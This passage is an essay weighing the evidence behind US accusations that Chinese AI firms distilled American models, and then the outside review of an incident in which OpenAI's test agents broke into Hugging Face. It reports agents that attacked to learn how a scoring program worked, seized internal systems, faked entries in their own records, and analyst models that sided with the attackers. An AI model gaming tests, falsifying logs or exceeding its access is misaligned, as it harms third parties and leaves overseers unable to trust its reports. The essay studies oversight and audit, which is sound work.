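The agencies also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out "the true cost" of the distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 had stated that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so people who quoted it as the model's full cost were wrong. The distilled data would also have cost little to buy. Five billion tokens would have cost $75,000 at $15 per million, Anthropic's 2025 list price for output from its mid-range Claude models. The agencies may have meant what American companies spent on developing their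 models, but DeepSeek never had to pay that.

These errors are a reason to discount the parts of the advisory that outsiders can't check, just as Powell's loose paraphrase of an intercepted call was a reason to be careful with his other claims. They don't show that the main accusation is false, because an official who muddled the dates could still have had sound records of who used which model.

Outsiders can also confirm that the grey market exists. The agencies described "transfer stations", services that resell access to American models and hide the customer's location. Anyone can look for these services and buy from them, though a purchase would not reveal who the other customers are.

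### What only the companies' logs can show

Most of the specific charges must rest at least partly on the American developers' records. According to the advisory, MiniMax sent Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, text meant to make the tool treat itself as a MiniMax product. Anthropic would have those messages, but outsiders have only the agencies' description.

The logs are probably good evidence that somebody sent the requests, but weaker evidence of who sent them. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. The accusation therefore depends on whether Anthropic correctly linked the accounts to one another and then to a particular company. Resellers make this harder, because one reseller's transfer station may carry requests from a large laboratory, a student and a small software firm.

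A company can also use a model heavily without distilling it. The agencies themselves wrote that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development. This would break Anthropic's ban on Chinese companies, but it is different from training a model on Claude's answers. A developer may also send thousands of questions to a rival's model to compare it with its own. Without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell how many of the 16 million exchanges were for software development or comparison.

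The logs could also miss some distillation. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that foreign developers had been buying records of other people's conversations, held through legitimate accounts. A company could train on those records without opening an account itself.

OpenAI and Google have complained of similar activity, and their logs are separate from Anthropic's, so their complaints should provide some corroboration. The US agencies' advisory adds less than it seems to, because the agencies may have relied on the same companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports the advisory's claim that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. Anthropic had made the same claim in February.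 If the agencies got it from Anthropic, they repeated it without independently confirming it, as Germany did with Curveball's claims about mobile factories.

Mistakes in reading the logs could hurt ordinary customers. The agencies advised developers to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that any customer wrongly flagged would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Kadi, by contrast, knew that he was on a list and could sue.

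### What must rest on inference or intelligence

A log records the answers a customer received, but not what the customer did with them. The agencies wrote that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model". To know this, they would need an informant at Moonshot, intercepted messages or some trace in the finished model. If they had none of these, they inferred it from the timing and subject of the questions. The passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot cite only DeepSeek's technical report, so a reader can't tell whether the claim rests on a report from inside the company or on an educated guess.

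They were open about inferring from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' work and not a supplement to it. That conclusion is doubtful because a company can make a very large number of requests and still gain little from them.

The claim about Beijing was more cautious. According to the advisory's summary, the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence agencies' analytic standards define "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%. If the advisory used that scale, it left a 20% to 45% chance that the government had not known.

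"Awareness" is also a weak claim, because the advisory does not say which officials knew, or when. By the end of February 2026 any official who read the news knew what Anthropic had alleged, so in that sense Beijing was almost certainly aware of the later activity. It would mean much more if a ministry had known in 2024 that DeepSeek was using false accounts, and more still if a ministry had told it to use them. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory and treated the government's awareness as an inference.

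Some readers still inferred a stronger claim. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* described the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by China's leaders. A government can be aware of a practice without doing anything to encourage it. At the ICJ, Serbia's awareness of the danger at Srebrenica counted against it only because the Genocide Convention obliged it to prevent genocide, and no similar convention obliges China to enforce Anthropic's terms of use.

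### The claim about smuggled chips

A separate accusation rested entirely on intelligence. In February 2026 Reuters reported that a senior Trump administration official had said DeepSeek trained its next model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, which American rules barred from sale to China. The official thought the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how Washington had learned this or how DeepSeek had obtained them, though smuggling was the obvious explanation.

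The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that might reveal the chips. Anyone who accepts this will take a lack of such signs as proof of concealment, so outsiders lose one of the few ways they could test the accusation. Satellite photographs cannot show which chips are inside a data centre. When The Information, a technology news site, made a similar claim about DeepSeek in December 2025, Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate it. But Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China and would have had reason to downplay the story.

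American officials have since acted on suspicions about chips without publishing much more. On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, which now needs an American licence to buy advanced chips. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* reports that the department cited a significant risk that Apex and six other companies were diverting chips or might do so, but did not detail any violation by Apex. Alibaba told Bloomberg that the listing was "erroneous" and that Apex had never diverted restricted chips (*US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*).

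The listing marks Apex as a suspect, much as the sanctions marked Kadi, and Alibaba promised to fight the listing by every legal means. American courts do give Chinese companies some chance of a hearing. In late October, in a separate dispute, a federal judge had blocked some of the restrictions that followed the Pentagon's listing of Alibaba as a supporter of China's military.

### China's replies

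The Chinese government answered the advisory within a day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, urged Washington not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength, according to AP. Chen and Li (2026) reported the commerce ministry's fuller reply in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run Global Times. The ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It said that calling distillation an attack was a double standard, and that China would retaliate if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

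Much of this is right. The advisory describes distillation as legitimate and useful, and the legal basis for calling it theft is thin. The complaint about double standards also has some merit, because American developers face lawsuits from authors and artists whose work they trained on without permission. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted his American company xAI trained on OpenAI's output.

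The ministry also said that Americans had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. In one case reported by the South China Morning Post, Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data. But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights, so nobody needed a false account to use that model. The ministry's defence of distillation in general does not address the accusation that Chinese companies used false accounts and disguised their location.

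None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions about the advisory. Moonshot had told Chinese media in July that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. DeepSeek had earlier said that it trained V3 on material from the web and did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI, according to Republic World's *US State Dept Orders Global Warning About Alleged AI Thefts by DeepSeek*. DeepSeek's account could be true even if V3 sometimes sounds like ChatGPT, because people have posted a lot of ChatGPT's writing online.

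The accused companies hold records that could support their denials. Moonshot could let an auditor inspect its records of what it trained Kimi K3 on. It has commercial reasons not to, much the same as Anthropic's reasons for keeping its logs private, so its refusal is only weak evidence against it.

### How much does distillation explain?

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that many researchers were unconvinced by the accusation against Kimi K3. They pointed to the lack of evidence, and some stressed the model's technical innovations. But Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, said in February that theft through distillation was clearly part of the reason for China's rapid progress.

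These views conflict less than they seem to, because a Chinese company could have trained on Claude's answers without owing most of its success to them. The researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, calls the number of exchanges a crude measure of their effect, because using another model's outputs well is a research problem. Researchers have often found that training on a particular stronger model's outputs unexpectedly made a weaker model worse.

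Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, is among the American researchers who say distillation may have helped Chinese companies earlier but is not the main reason for their recent advances. His opinion deserves extra weight because OpenAI is one of the accusers.

The timing also limits what Moonshot could have gained from Fable 5. Anthropic published that model's safety documentation in June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Developers build a model's basic abilities in pretraining, which takes enormous computing power, and then refine it for particular tasks in post-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), said that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training. A few weeks of access to Fable 5 could have improved Kimi K3 at that stage, but could hardly have supplied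 its basic abilities.

Some of the best evidence that Chinese companies rely on distillation comes from people close to them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, an account of visits to Chinese laboratories, describes researchers who tried local suppliers of training data and found the quality poor, which would give them a reason to turn to American models. In November a person familiar with Z.AI told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay its next flagship model. Z.AI would gain nothing from this claim, although its rivals might want to spread it. If the claim is true, Z.AI relied on the outputs of American models enough that restricting them slowed its work. But the claim comes from one unnamed source, and new American limits on overseas computing also threatened to delay the model.

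Several Chinese companies therefore probably trained on the outputs of American models against the developers' rules. Much less evidence supports the claim that this was the "critical core" of their work.

### Who gains from the accusation

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Kimi K3 and similar models have been winning US customers because they are cheaper, and sanctions could remove them from the market. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that blacklisting would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. The accusation also helps companies that have to explain to investors why rivals with fewer chips have nearly caught up.

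CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, also described the harm in commercial terms. He urged companies to protect themselves against campaigns that "threaten to close the gap in advancements made by American companies", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Agencies that see their task as protecting an American lead may be less inclined to look for innocent explanations.

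The critics have interests too. Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that signed an open letter in July against "sweeping restrictions" on techniques such as distillation. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft rents out computing power to run them. None of these motives shows that anyone lied, but the accusers' motives probably make them more likely to raise false alarms.

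### Other governments

In the spring, the State Department ordered American diplomats to warn foreign governments about models distilled from American ones and to "lay the groundwork" for later steps, according to a cable seen by Reuters and reported in GMA News' *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*. A government that took the warning seriously might keep such models out of its ministries or refuse to rent computing power to the companies that made them.

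Many Western and some Asian governments had already banned their officials from using DeepSeek, but they cited data privacy, so the bans do not show that they believed the company had copied American models. DeepSeek's models have remained among the most popular on sites that host open models. This does not show that users disbelieved the US accusations, since they may have believed them and not cared.

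Only American agencies signed the September advisory. By contrast, agencies from twelve other countries joined the United States in an August 2025 advisory about Chinese hacking of telecommunications networks, which also named Chinese companies. Those hackers had attacked networks in many countries, so several governments could check the American account against their own records. Only American developers hold the logs of the distillation, so allied agencies have little to check before signing. China's threat of countermeasures also gives cautious governments a reason to stay quiet, whatever they believe. European governments may soon have to address the accusations, since Moonshot has been trying to rent more computing power in Europe.

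### What Anthropic left out of its espionage report

Anthropic had already faced complaints about an accusation that outsiders could not check. In November 2025 it reported that a group had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. It said it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It also said the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

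Security specialists, including the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as internet addresses, file fingerprints and domain names. Other companies could have searched their own systems for these traces to find out whether the same group had attacked them, and security firms could have compared the traces with those of known Chinese groups. Because the report left them out, readers had to trust Anthropic about who the attackers were and how much the AI had done.

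Anthropic also had to correct its announcement within a day. It had first written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The mistake made the attack sound far faster than it was. But Anthropic also volunteered that Claude had sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. That admission would be unusual if the report were marketing, as some critics suspected.

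The organisations that the hackers attacked could at least examine their own computers, and Anthropic said it had notified those affected. Distillation has no outside victim who can confirm the accusation, so an accuser needs to publish more evidence to be equally convincing.

### Evidence that others could corroborate

In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), the law professor Kristen Eichensehr argued that international law should require governments that publicly accuse others of cyberattacks to publish enough evidence to allow cross-checking or corroboration. They would not have to release all their evidence, but other states, security companies and researchers should be able to test the accusation using their own knowledge.

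The September advisory meets this standard for the methods it describes. Developers and cloud companies can look for accounts that run around the clock or reach their usage limit as soon as they are opened, and can check whether these patterns appear in clusters. The advisory does much worse on who was responsible, because a cloud company that finds such a cluster can't tell from it whether the accounts belong to Moonshot, StepFun or a reseller with a thousand small customers. The claim about the chips fails completely because the official gave no evidence.

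The agencies had some good reasons to withhold evidence. Publishing internet addresses and payment details could expose innocent customers of a reseller, and companies that learn how investigators traced them will hide better next time. But the agencies could have dated each campaign correctly, said which claims came from logs and which from intelligence, and published a sample of the suspicious prompts, all without exposing an informant.

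An American developer could go further and create evidence that anyone can test. Suppose Anthropic chose 20 harmless, arbitrary details, such as which of ten equally good examples Claude gives for some obscure point, and used them only in its answers to suspected distillers. It could publish an encrypted list of them in advance and reveal the key after a Chinese company released its next model. A model that had never seen the answers would match about two of the 20, with about a one in 100 billion chance of matching 15 or more. Because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, researchers in any country could run the test.

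Some evidence suggests that such marks survive training. Tom Sander and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that training on text with a hidden statistical pattern can leave detectable traces in the new model, even when that text is only 5% of the training data. A company that knew about the marks might rewrite the answers to remove them. A match would prove that the model had learned from the answers but not who had collected them, since a reseller might have passed them on.

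A neutral auditor could settle more by comparing Anthropic's logs with Moonshot's training data and announcing only how many passages appear in both. Moonshot could cheat by removing any copied passages before handing over the data, so the auditor would need to confirm that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on that data.

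## The Hugging Face incident: outside reviewers and a company's private records

Nobody outside Moonshot has inspected its training records, but outsiders read some of OpenAI's in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that uses a computer to carry out a task over many steps.) On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a joint report based on records that the public cannot see.

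OpenAI admitted the intrusion, unlike the Chinese companies that American agencies accused of distillation. The reviewers did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken any law or agreement. The open questions were how many agents took part, why they did it, and whether the company should have stopped them sooner. OpenAI held nearly all the evidence on these questions.

### Two companies' records

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert on 19 July led its staff to a store of stolen Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

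This match is strong evidence because the two companies had kept their records separately. In its own published timeline, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the attackers and, like OpenAI, dated the intrusion into its systems to 11 to 13 July. Anyone who distrusts OpenAI can rely on Hugging Face for the dates. But Hugging Face's logs could not show what the agents had written to one another on OpenAI's computers, or why they attacked.

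For weeks the public learned few details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists that the company was still investigating.

### Who the reviewers were and what they saw

OpenAI chose its outside reviewers, and its own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. One reviewer was the security company CrowdStrike, which OpenAI (2026) said was helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done. OpenAI said in its technical report that CrowdStrike was among the experts retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. Companies often hire investigators through lawyers because doing so can keep the investigators' work confidential. OpenAI's reports describe CrowdStrike's support only in OpenAI's words, so they give a reader who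 distrusts OpenAI little more reason to believe its account.

The other reviewers were far more open about their terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. The reviewers took no payment, but OpenAI let them use about $400,000 worth of computing on its models for the analysis.

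METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. One, requested by OpenAI, was whether the hacking test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier warning signs, the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's response. The reviewers could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had blocked access to it, reportedly even for its own researchers.

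OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except an outline of its scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. It also commented on drafts, and the reviewers changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

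The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to those conclusions. The statement is useful only if the reviewers could have published the opposite. METR implies that they could, but the published terms do not explicitly bar OpenAI from editing the statement.

### Was the file complete?

A reviewer who sees only what a company hands over may get a misleading selection. METR tested for this by taking random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them among the transcripts it had received at the time, about 285. Of 15 messages about the attack, it could trace only three. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six, then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

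OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. They came from a simple search, and METR could see how it worked. The same kind of test now suggested that the agents in the file had produced well over 95% of the messages.

The larger file changed the findings. The reviewers learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in faking parts of their own records, so even an honest report published after the second visit would have missed this. OpenAI at first preferred to keep using the smaller file because assembling more data would take time, but it deserves credit for expanding the file when doing so could only produce more embarrassing results.

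The test cannot rule out every omission, since both sets of records came from OpenAI. If the company had removed the same agents from the messages and the transcripts, nothing would have looked missing. METR saw no sign of this, and OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The agents might also have altered the messages. By 19 July the agents had gained administrative control of the system that stored the messages, which OpenAI did not copy until the next day. METR thought significant changes were unlikely but could not rule them out.

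### Using a model from the incident to analyse it

The three reviewers could not have read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens. If a typical one had three million tokens, or about 2.2 million words, a fast reader would need about 150 hours for it and nearly a century of working time for the full set. The reviewers therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same OpenAI model that about 5% of the attackers had run on.

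These analysts made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacker submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository with a harmless-sounding description. One analyst failed to explain that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

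METR checked samples by hand but could not rule out that the model it used to read the transcripts had lied to it. Running more copies of that model would not have solved this, since they could all make the same mistake. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asked whether METR could have used another company's model. Having that model reread even a few dozen transcripts would have given a rough idea of how often the first one erred.

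### Where the two reports disagree

METR and OpenAI mostly counted different things. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI counted the damage, including 41 Hugging Face servers on which its agents had run commands. Hugging Face can check the number of servers against its own records, but outsiders have to trust METR and the software that sorted its transcripts for the number of agents.

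The two accounts differ more on motive. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the hacking test. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, because they had already worked out the answers but believed the program would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. METR used software to classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled about 60% as mainly interested in the scoring program and 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' work. The reviewers had no time to check these labels carefully, and the motives overlapped, with 89 of the 100 agents showing at least some interest in solutions or other agents' work.

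METR's account is still more convincing because it explains why agents that already had the answers kept attacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, concedes that many continued for the reason METR gives. The difference matters to anyone who relies on such tests, because a model that studies how to fool the examiner could undermine the test itself, which is worse than inflating its score by looking up answers.

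The two reports conflict most sharply over the records. METR found faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its file. All were small and obvious trials, though it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements could both be true if OpenAI meant that no agent had changed a log afterwards, because a log can accurately store a false result. But METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and neither report resolves the difference, which affects how far readers can trust OpenAI's logs.

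The reports also contain an apparent discrepancy that neither mentions. METR cites an estimate by the developers of ExploitGym, the hacking test, that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way. OpenAI reported that its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or only 22%. The estimate may be too high, or models may have cheated to get correct answers on some of the impossible tasks. OpenAI's scorer did not check how models found their answers, so OpenAI's earlier results on this test may also be inflated.

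### What OpenAI knew, in its own words

The public has only OpenAI's account of its own conduct. OpenAI admitted that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal system. The company made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the attack followed within days.

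These admissions are believable because they make OpenAI look careless, and a company has little reason to invent them. OpenAI's excuses and reassurances deserve more caution. It wrote that the leaders who handled the July alarm had not been aware of the message board or its significance. Emails and interviews might confirm this, but METR's terms did not let it look into the matter.

OpenAI also claimed that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this test may overstate how well they work. A better test would use an incident that the monitors' designers had not studied.

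### How others received the reports

Journalists treated the findings as serious. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) ranked the episode among the most consequential shocks in AI's history, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the missed warnings. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* asked whether the industry's calls for a slowdown deserved consideration.

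The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) attributed the figure of 700 to an "independent review" and reported that the attack lasted six days. The message board was active for roughly six days within METR's dates, but the intrusion itself lasted about half that time.

Some researchers disputed the word "independent". One LessWrong commenter argued that no other industry would call a report independent if the company under investigation could redact it, and pointed out that METR's future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The commenter praised the reviewers' work and wanted them to have powers like those of US government air crash investigators. Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the reviewers back, and that the result was much better than a report from the company alone.

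The reviewers reached their own conclusions, including one about motive that differed from OpenAI's, but OpenAI decided what they could investigate and made the final decision on what they could reveal. Nobody in the review acted for Hugging Face or the public, whereas Britain's special advocates at least acted for the person facing the secret evidence.

Another critic, in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, complained that OpenAI's report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning. That criticism is fair of the technical report, but OpenAI's summary contains more than a dozen such quotations. These show that some agents recognised the attack was wrong, though OpenAI chose the quotations and nobody outside the company can check how typical they are.

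In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. Senate committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, so they could obtain the internal messages that METR had no right to see.

### Embedded evaluators and external auditors

METR had its own reason to want the arrangement to succeed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had just called for outside researchers to conduct or review inquiries into serious incidents. In September 2026, companies promised more permanent outside review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month, both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for external auditors.

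METR arrived two months after the first warning signs. An evaluator already embedded at OpenAI might have heard about the message board in May and asked why the tests were continuing. But an evaluator who spends years inside a company also has more to lose by offending it.

On 27 June OpenAI's monitoring tool correctly raised an alarm, and staff investigated it as they were supposed to. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had responded would have passed the company. The failure was the staff's judgement that the test could continue, so an auditor would need the authority to question such decisions.

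For strangers to trust either evaluator, both would have to publish their terms before starting work, including who pays them, who can dismiss them and which subjects are off limits. Afterwards they should list the records they requested but did not get, and report a completeness test like METR's. The company could still remove trade secrets and hazardous details, but the evaluators should control a short statement on whether the cuts affected their conclusions. These disclosures would not reveal a model's weights or help a hacker.

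Outside reviewers would also need to build a track record by publishing how many incidents they examined and how many times they found nothing wrong. The Hugging Face report adds less to such a record than it might appear to, because OpenAI had admitted the attack eight days before the reviewers arrived. No case has yet shown whether reviewers working under these terms could announce a breach that the company denied.
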